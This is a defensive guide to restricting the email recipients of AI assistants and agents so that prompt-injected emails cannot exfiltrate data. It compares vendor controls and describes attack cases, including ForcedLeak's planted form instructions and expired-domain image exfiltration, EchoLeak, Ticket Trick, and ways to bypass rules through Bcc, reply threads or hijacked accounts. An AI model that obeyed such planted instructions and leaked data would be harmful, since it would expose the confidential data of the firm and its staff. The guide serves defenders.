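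In Enterprise workspaces with the feature, an administrator can stop ChatGPT from reading Outlook messages that have chosen sensitivity labels. If Northfield gave the email containing the payroll figures one of those labels, the model would never receive it and so couldn't leak it, whatever the recipient rule allowed. But the setting doesn't check labels inside attachments, so a labelled payroll file attached to an unlabelled email could still reach the model.

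Administrators who restrict mail from particular mailboxes should also look at shared ones. OpenAI's *Outlook email and calendar app for ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT can send plain-text email from a shared or delegated mailbox if the user's Microsoft permissions and the workspace settings allow it. For example, a mail flow rule that covers only a finance manager's own address would miss a message that her assistant sent from a shared support address.

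OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data. On personal accounts and Business accounts that customers set up themselves, the setting blocks an app's write actions when they conflict with its protections against data exfiltration. Users can turn it off for a single chat. In managed workspaces, the administrator chooses which apps and actions to allow in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI advises against enabling write actions there, even for trusted apps, unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see the result.

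This advice sets a better standard than a domain check because it concerns who ultimately reads a message. Before allowing email to Northfield's support mailbox, the administrator would have to find out who reads the mailbox and where its ticketing system sends copies. But Lockdown Mode doesn't provide this information, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode prevents every leak.

### Google Workspace Studio

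Workspace Studio lets people automate tasks without programming. A user assembles a "flow" from steps, such as reading a new email, having Google's Gemini model write a reply, and saving the reply as a draft. When Google launched Studio, flows could draft emails but not send them, so a planted email couldn't cause a leak unless a person sent the draft. Leaks were still possible, since people sometimes send drafts without checking the address.

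Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) announced steps that act without the user, including sending email, along with new controls for administrators. The new steps began to reach customers on Google's faster release schedule on 20 August 2026. The rollout to other customers began on 1 September and was to take up to 15 days.

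Administrators can disable particular kinds of step, so a firm that doesn't need sending can turn it off. Administrators can also disable webhooks, which let a flow exchange data with outside web services. If a firm restricts email but leaves webhooks on, data may still leave through them.

For steps that share data outside the organisation, Google's *Require approval for flows* describes three settings:

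| Setting | What happens before a flow shares data externally |
|---|---|
| Always | The user has to approve the step each time |
| Let user decide (the default) | Currently the same as "Always" |
| Never | The flow continues without asking |

Google plans to change the default so that users can approve a step permanently. The flow could then send externally without asking again. A firm that keeps "Let user decide" could therefore lose the approval requirement without changing any settings. An administrator can keep the requirement by selecting "Always" now.

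Steps that connect to third-party services have their own approval setting, which defaults to "Never". This is harmless at first because the connections are off by default. An administrator who turns them on should review the approval setting at the same time, especially if one of the services can send messages.

Requiring approval for external sharing doesn't stop an assistant from sending the payroll summary to an internal recipient who shouldn't have it. It also relies on the user to notice a wrong address, and someone who approves dozens of routine messages a day may stop checking the addresses.

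#### Blocking external recipients with DLP

Some editions of Google Workspace also let administrators write data loss prevention (DLP) rules for Studio. DLP rules inspect the content, labels or audience of a transfer, and Google applies them before each step of a flow runs. A rule can have a content condition, which checks the data, and an audience condition, which checks who will see the result. If the conditions match, Studio stops the flow, asks the user for approval, or only logs the event.

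An administrator can create an internal-only rule by making the content condition match any data, selecting external users as the audience, and choosing to block. Google gives this combination as an example. If a planted email caused a flow at Northfield to address the payroll summary to an outsider, Studio would stop that run before sending the summary and notify the user. The flow would still run again when the next email arrived.

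Google also offers an audience condition that covers everyone, including the person who created the flow. Google describes no condition for a chosen list of outside domains, so Northfield couldn't use the audience condition to let flows email one supplier while blocking everyone else. It could require approval for all external recipients, but that would again tire users with approval requests.

Google gives each organisation's account a customer ID, and Studio treats any recipient with a different ID, or none, as external. Gmail's DLP can use other settings, such as a list of trusted domains, so the same supplier might count as trusted in Gmail but external in Studio. An administrator who copies a rule from Gmail to Studio should test it again. The customer ID also doesn't show who reads a message after it arrives, and Studio may not detect outside members when someone shares a Drive file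 with a group.

The audience condition is still a better defence against exfiltration than the content condition. In an example from Google, a flow watches a confidential spreadsheet, has Gemini write an email about a harmless part of it, and sends the email to a group with an outside member. A rule that checks only for sensitive content in each step's inputs allows the email, because neither the harmless part nor Gemini's text contains any. A rule that also checks the source stops the flow at the Gemini step, while one that checks instead for an external audience stops the flow when it tries to send the email.

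Labels are an especially weak basis for a rule here, because text that Gemini writes from a labelled document doesn't inherit the label. For example, if Gemini lists everyone's salary using a payroll summary labelled "confidential", the list won't carry that label. Studio also doesn't scan sources that Gemini finds for itself, or documents that appear only as links. These gaps affect an external-audience rule that matches any data much less, because it doesn't depend on recognising sensitive material.

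DLP for Studio comes with these editions:

- Frontline Standard and Plus
- Enterprise Standard and Plus
- Enterprise Essentials Plus
- Education Fundamentals, Standard and Plus

Business Starter, Standard and Plus include Studio and its approval settings, so a small firm on one of these plans can disable the sending steps or ask users to approve external messages. It can't use a DLP rule to block external recipients, because these plans don't include DLP.

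Google has also added the flow's identifier and owner to the log entry for each email sent by a newly created flow. An administrator can suspend a flow or withdraw its access to a particular service. These features make it easier to find the flow that sent an unwanted message and prevent more, but they don't block the first one.

### Microsoft Copilot Studio

People use Copilot Studio to build assistants that connect to Microsoft's products and outside services through "connectors". According to Microsoft, an administrator can use data policies to sort connectors into three groups: "Business", "Non-business" and "Blocked". An assistant can't use a blocked connector, and it can't move data between a business connector and a non-business one.

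The groups can prevent some leaks. If the Outlook connector is in the business group and the connector for web requests is in the other, an assistant can't read mail and post it to a website. But the Outlook connector can both read and send mail, so the grouping doesn't stop an assistant from using that connector alone to find the payroll summary and email it to an attacker.

For some connectors, the administrator can also list the permitted destinations. Microsoft describes such lists for web requests and for the SharePoint sites and public websites that an assistant uses as sources, but its guide to these policies describes none for email recipients. A firm could still restrict recipients by other means, such as a mail flow rule on its mail server.

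An administrator who can only allow or block Outlook can still decide separately for different sets of assistants. A data policy can cover all of a firm's environments, which are separate areas for building and running assistants, or only some of them. Northfield could allow Outlook in one environment for the few assistants that need to send mail, and block it everywhere else. It would then have a short list of assistants to review closely.

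An administrator can also block event triggers, which start an assistant automatically when something happens. If an assistant runs whenever mail arrives, an attacker can start it by sending an email. If the trigger is blocked, the attacker's email has no effect until someone uses the assistant, and that person may notice an odd result. Microsoft lists data exfiltration among the reasons to block triggers.

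Microsoft has enforced these policies for all customers since early 2025 and no longer supports exemptions for individual assistants. But a connector that the administrator hasn't sorted goes into the policy's default group, so its availability depends on a default that someone may have chosen years earlier.

#### Finding assistants that can email outsiders

Since a data policy does not always restrict recipients, administrators need to know which assistants can send email and to whom. Microsoft publishes hunting queries, which security staff run over their organisation's records to find possible problems. *Copilot Studio AI Agents*, an entry in an independent index of these queries, describes one that finds assistants configured to send email outside the organisation's domains. The entry recommends asking each assistant's owner whether the external email is necessary.

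The query doesn't block anything, and a message may have been sent before anyone runs the query. It also searches for a known kind of configuration. If the builder lets the model choose the recipient during each run, the configuration may contain no outside address.

Maester, a community project that checks Microsoft security settings, has a test called MT.1116 that flags assistants in which AI-generated content can influence the recipient, subject or body of an email. Maester rates the problem as high severity. The test would probably flag many useful assistants, because people often use a model to write the body. For recipients, Maester advises builders to use a fixed list that neither the user nor the model can change.

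A builder can restrict recipients without any special feature by fixing the addresses in advance. For example, an assistant that sends a daily sales report can always send it to the same three managers. The builder should also fix the Cc and Bcc fields or leave them out. Fixed addresses don't work for an assistant that has to answer whoever writes in, and they protect the firm only as long as nobody edits the assistant.

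### Gumloop

Gumloop's customers build AI agents and automated workflows that use services such as Gmail and Slack. Its App Rules are the most flexible recipient controls among these vendors. Gumloop's *App Rules* explains that a rule can examine the arguments of a tool call, including an email's recipients, and block the call or tag it. A tagged message still goes out, but it appears in a log for administrators. A rule can also make the agent pause until a person approves the message.

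*Your AI agents, your rules* (Brodeur-Urbas, 2026), which announced the feature, gives an example that forbids agents to send email outside two named domains, one for a company and one for its contractors. This is a true allowlist, and it would suit a firm like Northfield that has to write to a few suppliers. Gumloop's *How Do I Restrict the Actions My Agent Can Take?* (2026) gives another example, which blocks a single address. Like any blocklist, it could prevent an embarrassing mistake but does little against an attack.

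Gumloop customers describe a rule in ordinary language and an AI model turns it into code, as with OpenAI's action constraints. Gumloop then runs the code without consulting a model, so instructions in a planted email can't create an exception. Brodeur-Urbas claims that no agent can use persuasion to get past a policy. This is plausible for calls that match the rule, but a rule can be wrong, and a tool can still change the recipients after the check.

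Rules can apply to a whole organisation or to a single agent. If several apply, any one can block a message, and no other rule can override the block. A Northfield team could therefore make the company's rule stricter for its own agent but couldn't loosen it. According to Gumloop's *App Policies*, the feature is available only to Enterprise customers, and only users with an administrator or security role can open the organisation's settings page.

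Gumloop allows a call when there is no rule for it. If it can't evaluate a rule, perhaps because the code contains an error, it blocks the call. Blocking is the safer way to fail, but it doesn't help when a rule runs properly and checks the wrong thing. For example, a condition that examines only the "to" field produces no error when the attacker's address is in Bcc.

When a rule blocks a message, the agent receives an error and, according to Gumloop, may try a different tool, ask the user or give up. An organisation that restricts Gmail should therefore write similar rules for Outlook, Slack and any other tool the agent could use to send messages.

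With the approval option, the agent pauses and shows the user a card with the proposed email, which the user can approve or reject. The card also has a box marked "Don't ask again for this tool", which automatically approves future calls to that tool. A user who ticks it after a harmless email to a supplier might also approve a later email to an attacker. Blocking is safer for addresses that the firm never needs.

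Gumloop also has a setting called Domain Restrictions. Like OpenAI's Manage domains, it controls which accounts people may connect and does not limit who can receive messages.

### Checking a rule written in plain language

OpenAI and Gumloop both ask the customer to review a generated rule, and the reviewer may not be a programmer. Software can apply the sentence "only allow email to northfield.example" in two ways when a message has several recipients, although the wording seems clear.

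A correct rule blocks a message if at least one recipient is outside the permitted domains, while a faulty rule blocks it only if all of them are. The two rules always have the same result when there is one recipient. If Priya is in the To field and an attacker is in Bcc, the correct rule blocks the message, but the faulty one allows it because Priya's domain is permitted.

Nylas' *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* (2026) documents a condition, "is_not", that matches only when none of the recipients has the given value. A developer who wants to keep email within the company could easily write a rule that blocks a message when the recipient's domain "is_not" northfield.example. That rule would block an email sent only to an outside attacker, but allow the same email if a colleague at northfield.example were added as a recipient.

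Gumloop helps by running each new rule against recent tool calls and showing which ones it would have blocked. This is a good way to find legitimate messages that the rule would stop. It is less likely to reveal an attack that the rule would miss, because a firm's recent mail probably contains no such attack. The reviewer should try a few invented messages as well, using addresses that the firm controls:

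| Test message | Correct result | Fault if the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| To one colleague | Sent | The rule is too strict |
| To one outside address | Blocked | The rule isn't active, or doesn't cover this tool |
| To a colleague, with an outside address in Bcc | Blocked | The rule ignores Bcc, or accepts a message if any recipient is permitted |
| To an address at a longer domain that ends in the permitted one | Blocked | The rule compares only part of the domain |

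The tests should use every tool the assistant can send email or messages with, and someone should repeat them after changing the rule or connecting another app.

### How the controls compare

| Control | Who sets it | What it matches | Default | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI action constraints | The agent's builder | Details of an app action, such as the recipient's domain | None | Other agents, and data that apps return |
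| OpenAI parameter constraints | An administrator | The same details, across the workspace | None; optional | Fields that the rule omits, and changes by a custom tool |
| OpenAI approvals in conversations | An administrator or user | The type of action and its risk | "Allow low-risk actions" | Workspace agents |
| OpenAI Manage domains | An administrator | The account that someone connects | Any domain | All recipients |
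| Workspace Studio approvals | An administrator | Steps that share data externally | The user approves each time | Internal recipients |
| Workspace Studio DLP | An administrator, in some editions | Content, and whether the audience is external | No rule until someone creates one | Differences between one outside domain and another |
| Copilot Studio data policies | An administrator | The connector | The policy's default group | Recipients, once the policy allows the mail connector |
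| Gumloop App Rules | An administrator, or an agent's builder for that agent | Any argument of a tool call | Calls go through | Fields and apps that the rule omits |

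## Do blocks on external or new recipients stop an attacker who has already written in?

A rule against all external recipients stops the assistant from emailing the payroll summary to an outside attacker, even one who has already written in. Rules that allow known contacts, or replies to existing messages, often fail here, because the planted email can turn the attacker into a contact or a participant in a thread. These rules are easy to confuse, since all of them block an address that has never appeared in the mailbox. They differ in the data that the software checks:

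- **No external recipients.** The software compares the recipient's domain with a list of the organisation's own domains. Northfield's list has one entry, northfield.example.
- **No new recipients.** The software looks for the recipient's address in the user's past mail or address book.
- **Replies only.** The software looks up the message that the assistant is answering and allows only the people who sent or received it.

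An administrator writes the list of domains, and an outsider can't change it by sending an email. But outsiders write much of what is in a person's mailbox, including the sender and recipient fields of their own messages.

The new-recipient rule allows an email only if the software counts every recipient's address as known. The reply-only rule allows an answer to a message only if every recipient sent or received that message. An attacker who plants an email is its sender, so the reply-only rule always allows a reply to the attacker alone. The new-recipient rule also allows that reply if the software counts everyone who has written to the user as known.

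At Northfield, the rules would treat the payroll email like this:

| Proposed recipient | No external recipients | No new recipients | Replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside address that has never appeared in the mailbox | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| The outside address that sent the planted email | Blocks | Allows, if received mail makes an address known | Allows, in a reply to the planted email |
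| An existing supplier | Blocks | Allows | Allows, in a thread that includes the supplier |

The new-recipient and reply-only rules stop an attacker who writes from one address and asks for the data to be sent to another, unfamiliar one. But the attacker can get around them by writing from an address whose inbox they can read, which takes no extra effort.

The new-recipient rule is better at preventing mistakes. If the model misspells a supplier's address or uses a similar domain that belongs to someone else, the user has usually never written to that address. A person approving the message might not notice the difference.

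Under a reply-only rule, an assistant that replies to all may still write to several addresses the attacker chose, even when it is answering the right message. The sender of an email can set a separate address for replies and put anyone in Cc. The software can ignore a reply address that differs from the sender's, but some mailing lists and ticketing systems use one legitimately.

The software should also take the participants from one particular message, not from the whole conversation shown on screen. Mail programs group messages by subject lines and reference codes, which the sender supplies, so a conversation can include people who never received its earlier messages.

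### Counting only people the user wrote to first

One fix is to count an address as known only if the user has sent mail to it, so a stranger who has only written in remains unknown.

Treating everyone in the sent folder as a known contact isn't enough if the assistant can send replies. An attacker could begin with a harmless question about Northfield's opening hours. Once the assistant answers, the attacker's address is in the sent folder, and a planted email the following week would count as coming from a known contact. An automatic out-of-office reply could also add the address. The software should therefore treat people as known contacts only if the user emailed them first, in a message she wrote or approved herself.

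How often the rule interrupts people depends on their job. Northfield's finance manager mostly writes to established suppliers, so it would seldom interrupt her. A salesperson gets most new business from people who write in, and would have to approve the first reply to each of them. A new employee has no history, so every recipient would count as new. The software could use the whole firm's history instead, but then once one employee had corresponded with an address, every employee's assistant could write to it without approval.

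When a person approves an email to a new address, the approval should cover only that email. If approval permanently adds the address to the known list, an attacker can get an innocent email approved and ask for the payroll later. Approving each email separately would mean more prompts, though still fewer than prompting for every external email.

Old contacts are a problem too. The finance manager may have written to a contractor who left three years ago, and the contractor's address would still count as known. The software could stop counting an address as known after a year without contact, but she would then get an extra prompt for people she writes to rarely, such as an auditor.

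### Treating a reply as a new disclosure

Even a strict list of known contacts wouldn't stop the assistant from sending the payroll to the supplier, because the finance manager has actually written to the supplier before. The supplier isn't entitled to the payroll, but neither the new-recipient rule nor the reply-only rule checks what a message contains.

A firm can fix this by treating a reply as a new disclosure if it may carry data from outside the thread. The software checks which messages and files the model read before it wrote the reply. If every recipient had already sent or received all of those messages and already had access to all of those files, the reply can't disclose any of them to a new person. In the payroll attack, the model read the payroll summary, which neither the attacker nor the supplier has received, so the software blocks the reply or asks the finance manager.

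This test is deliberately strict because anything the model has read may be in the reply. Searching the reply for copied text would cause fewer interruptions, but it would miss the salaries if the model reworded or translated them. There are more precise ways to track where data came from, but they require changes to how the assistant works.

The simplest version gives the model only the thread it is answering and no search tool, so the payroll summary never gets into the model's input. But the thread itself may contain private material. Suppose the finance manager forwarded a supplier's quote to Priya, and the two discussed how much Northfield was willing to pay. Their messages may appear in the same thread as the quote, although the supplier never received them. The software should therefore give the model only the messages that every recipient of the reply has seen.

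This repair makes an assistant less useful, because much of its value comes from finding information elsewhere. If a supplier asks when Northfield will pay an invoice, the answer may be in a spreadsheet. If a customer suggests meeting on Thursday, the assistant has to check the calendar. A person would have to approve both replies, unless the firm exempts harmless sources, such as a published price list or the times when someone is free.

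A simpler fix is to let the user choose which message the assistant answers and have the software take the recipients from that message, as Nylas advises. The attacker can then receive a reply only if the finance manager chooses the planted email. This doesn't work for an assistant that answers new mail unattended, because the attacker triggers a reply just by writing in.

An unattended support assistant has a further problem because its job is to answer strangers. Rankiteo's *Noma Labs* summarises research by Noma, a security company, on attackers who send routine requests through support inboxes, web forms and other public channels. They exploit a faulty check on what the requester may see, which gets them confidential data without prompt injection. A reply-only rule can't prevent this, because the reply goes to the person who asked, which the rule allows. The firm has to limit what the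 assistant can look up for each sender, for example to that customer's own orders.

### How an allowlisted domain becomes unsafe

A firm that must write to outsiders can block external recipients by default and allow a few exceptions, but these exceptions can be unsafe from the start or become unsafe later.

Allowlisting a public mail provider's domain is unsafe from the start. If Northfield's freelance bookkeeper uses Gmail, an administrator might add gmail.com to the allowlist, which would let the assistant write to anyone with a Gmail account, including an attacker. The administrator should add the bookkeeper's full address instead. PromptArmor similarly advises administrators to avoid broad patterns in Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses if they cover sites that host content from the public.

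A firm that blocks email to public providers should check whether its assistant can still share files with people who use those providers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Purview DLP Blocks Sharing Files with Specific Domains or Users* (2026) describes a Microsoft preview feature that can block sharing SharePoint and OneDrive files with chosen domains or people. The feature doesn't cover email, and it works only as a blocklist.

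A supplier's domain becomes unsafe when an attacker takes over an account there. No recipient check can detect the change, because the address stays the same. The same is true of a colleague's compromised account. The attacker can also plant an email in a real invoice thread, and the assistant's reply will then pass the new-recipient and reply-only rules as well as the allowlist.

Listing one complete address instead of the supplier's whole domain reduces the number of accounts an attacker could use, but it doesn't help if the attacker has taken over the listed account. Northfield could also limit what the assistant sends to that address, for instance by allowing purchase orders and requiring approval for anything else. If the supplier reports a break-in, Northfield should suspend the entry until the supplier has secured its accounts.

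### Lapsed domains and ForcedLeak

Companies that close, merge or change their names sometimes stop paying for their old domains. Anyone can then register such a domain and receive mail sent to any address there. If a former supplier's domain is still on Northfield's allowlist, the assistant can send mail to the domain's new owner.

This also defeats several of the stricter rules. The new owner can recreate the address of the supplier's accounts clerk, whom the finance manager emailed for years. That address would pass an allowlist of complete addresses and a rule that accepts only people she wrote to first. It would also pass a reply-only rule if the assistant answered an old message from the clerk.

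The clearest demonstration of a lapsed allowlist entry in an AI product is ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. Noma found the flaw and published a report on 25 September 2025, which Nytro (2025) reposted in full in *ForcedLeak*. The list covered web addresses, not mail recipients, but a list of mail domains would have the same weakness.

Noma used Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that lets the public submit enquiries through a web form. Noma planted instructions in the form's description field, which accepts 42,000 characters. When an employee later asked Agentforce to deal with the enquiry, Agentforce also followed the planted instructions and looked up other potential customers' email addresses. Its answer then included an image whose web address contained the data, so loading the image sent the data to the server at that address. In *ForcedLeak*,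 Willison calls this a classic image exfiltration bug.

Salesforce's pages had a content security policy that should have prevented this. The policy lists the sites from which a browser may load material such as images. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. Noma considers this step essential because the data couldn't have left without a way around the list. The list seems to have been an obstacle until that domain expired.

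Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. Salesforce has since regained control of the domain, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that the company also began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for Agentforce's output. That list is another allowlist that someone has to keep up to date.

Someone who registers an expired domain could receive a password reset email meant for the previous owner and take over the account. The Hacker News reports that PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, blocked 1,800 email addresses at expired domains to prevent such takeovers.

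Northfield can reduce the risk by giving each outside entry an expiry date and an employee who has to renew it. The employee should confirm that the firm still deals with the supplier and that the supplier still uses the domain. This adds some regular work, and a few legitimate messages will fail when someone forgets to renew an entry.

Software can check public registration records between reviews. If a domain's registration date is later than the date Northfield added it to the list, someone has probably registered it again, and the software should suspend the entry. This check can miss a domain that changed hands without getting a new registration date, so it doesn't replace the review.

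### Keeping external mail away from the assistant

A firm can also stop the assistant from reading outsiders' email. The planted email still arrives, but it never enters the model's input, so its instructions have no effect. OpenAI's suggestion to limit searches to approved senders works the same way.

Microsoft offers a control of this kind in Purview, its set of data protection tools. An administrator can create a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, Microsoft's workplace assistants, from using email sent by outsiders. According to Microsoft, the rule compares the sender's domain with the organisation's accepted domains, which it has set up to receive mail. If the domain isn't among them, Copilot can't summarise the email, cite it or use it in an answer, but the user can still read it.

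The rule doesn't examine the body of the email, so an attacker can't get past it with clever wording. It would probably have stopped an attack like EchoLeak, an indirect prompt injection against Copilot that *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) gives as an example of the danger.

The feature is off by default and still in preview, which Microsoft began releasing in June 2026. Microsoft's *MC1301714* (2026), a notice to administrators, lists general availability for June 2027, moved back from January. Changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, so a firm that turns the rule on should wait before testing it.

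Office 365 for IT Pros tested the preview with a message from Google about payments. With the rule on, Copilot couldn't find the message, although it was still in the inbox. The rule also applies to mail that arrived before the administrator created it, so Copilot may answer a question differently than it did the day before. Asböck's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* shows that Copilot does tell users that it has left out restricted information.

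Excluding external mail makes Copilot much less useful for many jobs. Northfield's finance manager could no longer ask it to summarise suppliers' invoices or find a customer's complaint. Microsoft's description of the rule mentions no setting for trusted partners, and the rule can also exclude mail from within the same business. Some large companies have several separate but linked Microsoft 365 organisations, and Office 365 for IT Pros points out that the rule still treats mail between them as external.

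An administrator can limit the drawbacks by applying the rule only to people whose mailboxes are especially sensitive. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests using an administrative unit, Microsoft's way of grouping accounts, to apply it to executives. But according to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot policies don't support administrative units. Asböck instead describes choosing the users in the policy itself, which is probably the method to try.

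The rule leaves other ways for an outsider's text to reach the model:

- If a colleague forwards the planted email, the new message comes from a northfield.example address, so Copilot can probably read it.
- Copilot still uses files in SharePoint and OneDrive. If someone saves a supplier's attachment there, the rule for external email doesn't exclude it.
- A user can upload an outsider's document directly into a conversation with Copilot. Microsoft says that DLP can't scan the contents of such files.

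It also covers only Microsoft 365 Copilot and the Copilot Studio assistants that a firm publishes there, according to Microsoft's *RM561552* (2026), an entry in its public product plans. If Northfield publishes a Copilot Studio assistant somewhere else, or connects Outlook to ChatGPT, it can't count on this rule to keep external mail out. The rule doesn't limit whom an assistant may email either, so Northfield would still need a recipient restriction in case planted instructions arrive by another route.

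## What happens when an outsider can read an internal address?

An internal-only rule stops an attacker who can read mail only at an outside address, but not one who can read mail at an internal address. The rule's main weakness is that the software checks the address the payroll summary is sent to, but the summary's secrecy depends on who ends up reading it.

An attacker who breaks into an account may be able to read internal mail. Firms also give outsiders access through support software, groups and guest accounts, and often forget that they have.

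### Compromised accounts

Suppose an attacker has taken over the account of Priya, who works in sales and can't open the payroll summary. The attacker can't open it from her account either, but can use the account to email the finance manager and include instructions for the assistant to send Priya the summary. The sender and the recipient both have northfield.example addresses, so the reply passes an internal-only rule, and the attacker can read the summary in Priya's mailbox. A rule that keeps outsiders' mail away from the assistant doesn't help, because the planted email came from an internal account.

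The internal-only rule still makes the attack harder, because the attacker first has to break into an account at each firm. Without the rule, an attacker would only have to send planted emails to many firms and wait for the data to arrive.

The rule also keeps the assistant's message inside the firm's mail system, where investigators can search the logs to see who received it. If they act before the attacker opens the message, they can delete it. They should rely on the server's logs, since an attacker who controls Priya's mailbox can delete the copy there. Once the attacker has read the salaries, the rule no longer helps, because it limits only the assistant and the attacker can copy the text out of Priya's mailbox.

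A dishonest employee doesn't need to break in. Against such an employee, the rule's main benefit is the log, which at least records whose mailbox received the data.

Account takeovers are common. Proofpoint's *From initial access to post-compromise abuse* reports that attackers took over at least one account at 67% of the company's customer organisations between November 2024 and November 2025. Those customers had more than 50 million accounts in total. Barracuda's *How AI and phishing-as-a-service are changing the email threat landscape* (2026) reports that 34% of companies have at least one takeover every month. Both companies sell protection against takeovers, and both figures count organisations, so they don't give the risk to any one account. A firm with 10,000 accounts is much more likely than a small firm to lose at least one.

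According to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026), 23% of the break-ins that Microsoft's response teams handled in the year to June 2026 began with phishing, up from 7% the year before. Microsoft also found that when an intrusion began with a valid account, the attackers went on to collect more passwords or other credentials in 52.2% of cases, so a firm that finds one compromised account should look for others.

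Phishers also seem to be targeting mailboxes more. APWG (2026), an industry group that tracks phishing, reports that 29.1% of phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2026 targeted webmail and other online software, up from 20% in the first. These are shares of all phishing attacks, so the number of attacks on mailboxes may have grown by more or less than this.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints of business email compromise to the United States' main cybercrime reporting system, with losses of about $3.05 billion. In this kind of fraud, criminals use or imitate a business email account, typically to redirect a payment. Imitating an account doesn't require access to it, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to how many mailboxes criminals can read.

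Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In Proofpoint's data, 59% of the organisations that lost accounts had it turned on for the compromised accounts. Attackers can put a fake login page between the user and the real one and capture the session after the user has passed both checks. Microsoft (2026) recommends passkeys and other phishing-resistant methods, which work only with the genuine site.

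When Northfield discovers a takeover, it should reset the account's credentials and end its open sessions, as Barracuda advises. It should also remove any apps the attacker connected to the mailbox, since Proofpoint warns that these often keep access after a password reset. The assistant shouldn't be able to write to the account until all this is done.

### Shared mailboxes and ticketing systems

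Several people at Northfield read support@northfield.example, and none of them is entitled to see the payroll. But the more serious risk is the ticketing system, the software support desks use to track requests.

A ticketing system turns each email to a support address into a ticket. It usually lets the requester read the ticket on a support website, and it may email updates to the requester and anyone copied on the ticket. So when an assistant sends a message to an internal support address, an outsider may be able to read it on the website or receive a copy by email.

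Who sees the payroll summary then depends on whether it starts a new ticket or joins an existing one. If it starts a new ticket, the software probably records the finance manager as the requester, because the message came from her mailbox. An outsider could read it only by posing as her or getting added to the ticket. If it joins a ticket that a customer opened, the customer may see it as an ordinary reply. Many systems give each ticket its own address at the firm's domain for replies, and an internal-only rule would allow these addresses too.

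#### Ticket Trick

In 2017, the Belgian security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire found that outsiders could read mail sent to internal addresses at many companies. He called the flaw Ticket Trick. The Next Web reported it that September in *This hacker gained access to hundreds of companies through their helpdesk*.

According to SecurityWeek's *Internal Communications of Many Firms Exposed by Helpdesk Flaws*, De Ceukelaire began with GitLab, which hosts software projects. GitLab gave each user a personal gitlab.com address for reporting problems by email, and any email sent there appeared in the user's own project. At the time, anyone who could receive a confirmation link at an address on a company's domain could join that company's workspace on Slack, the chat service. De Ceukelaire had the link sent to his gitlab.com address, read it in his project, and joined GitLab's internal chat.

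An internal-only rule at GitLab would have accepted that address, although GitLab had created it for an outsider.

De Ceukelaire then found a similar problem with ordinary support addresses. Many companies let people register on their support websites under any email address without proving that they owned it. The website then showed them every ticket sent from that address. SecurityWeek reports that he got into dozens of organisations this way and thought that hundreds might be at risk. The affected services included Zendesk, a widely used ticketing system, and Kayako, a competitor.

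Although the flaw wasn't in Slack itself, Slack added a random code to the addresses that its confirmation emails come from, so an attacker could no longer register as the sender. A random code wouldn't protect Northfield's payroll, because the finance manager's address isn't secret. Northfield would need its support website to verify every address before showing any tickets.

#### The Zendesk flaw of 2024

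In 2024, a 15-year-old researcher who publishes as Daniel found another way to read companies' Zendesk tickets. According to *CVE-2024-49193* (2024), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, Zendesk gave ticket access to anyone copied on an incoming email, was poor at detecting forged senders, and used predictable email addresses for individual tickets. An outsider could therefore pose as someone already on a ticket, copy in their own address, and read the ticket's whole history. INCIBE rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10.

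Daniel reported the problem through Zendesk's bug bounty programme, which at first rejected it because reports that relied on forged senders were out of scope. Zendesk confirmed a fix on 2 July 2024. According to the statement Daniel quotes, Zendesk began using a second spam filter on messages that join existing tickets. It also began holding back some automated emails from Apple and Google, including those Daniel had used to get into companies' Slack workspaces.

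Many companies had already protected themselves by turning off the feature that added people from the Cc field. For a firm that can do without the feature, this works better than a spam filter, because a forged email can't add anyone through the Cc field even if the filter misses it.

Ticketing systems can send mail to people the firm never meant to contact. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported in October that criminals were flooding inboxes with notifications from hundreds of companies that used Zendesk, which was possible because the companies didn't authenticate the people who opened tickets. The report concerned harassment through unwanted mail rather than stolen tickets, but it is a good reason to check where a ticketing system sends its notifications.

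The simplest remedy is to keep every ticketing address off the assistant's list of permitted recipients. If the assistant has to report faults to the support desk, Northfield can give the desk a separate internal mailbox with no link to the ticketing system. If that is impractical, Northfield should require verified accounts on the support website and turn off access through Cc. It should also set the software to treat messages from staff as private notes unless someone at the desk publishes them.

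### Groups, guests and directory entries

A domain check would let the assistant send the payroll summary to Northfield's project group, and so to the contractor who belongs to it.

Until recently, a Google group could have outside members even when a setting appeared to exclude them. Google (2026) explained in February that an administrator could still add an outsider, or someone could add another group that had outside members. Closing a group to outsiders also didn't remove those already in it.

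Google has been closing these gaps since June. A group that Google classes as internal can now contain only people from the organisation, and Google reclassifies existing groups with outside members as external. In Google's example, an internal team contains an external project group with two outsiders. When someone emails the team, the two outsiders no longer get the message, but they still get mail addressed to the project group. Google says it plans to support this filtering in all its applications in the long term, so a firm should test the ones its assistant uses.

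An assistant's software can check a group's members as well as its address. In Google's Workspace Studio example, the external-audience rule stopped the email because the group had one outside member. The same kind of rule should stop a flow from emailing the payroll summary to Northfield's project group.

But because of the gap Google admits for Drive files shared with groups, the contractor might still be able to open the payroll file if the flow shared it with the project group instead of emailing the figures. Northfield should test both actions, and block file sharing with groups if the rule doesn't catch it.

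Gmail's DLP has different limits. According to Google's *About DLP for Gmail*, rules apply to groups only if the administrator sets them for the whole organisation. For sent messages, blocking is the only action that works with groups. An administrator who writes a rule for the finance department alone, or one that warns the sender, shouldn't expect it to cover groups.

A check can also come too early, before the mail system has replaced the group's address with its members' addresses. HENNGE sells a DLP service that inspects a company's outgoing mail, and its *Email DLP Emails Subject to Email Routing Google Workspace* warns that when someone posts to a Google group that includes outside addresses, Google delivers the message to those addresses without passing it through the service. Even if Northfield had such a service and it worked correctly, the payroll could still go to the contractor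 without inspection.

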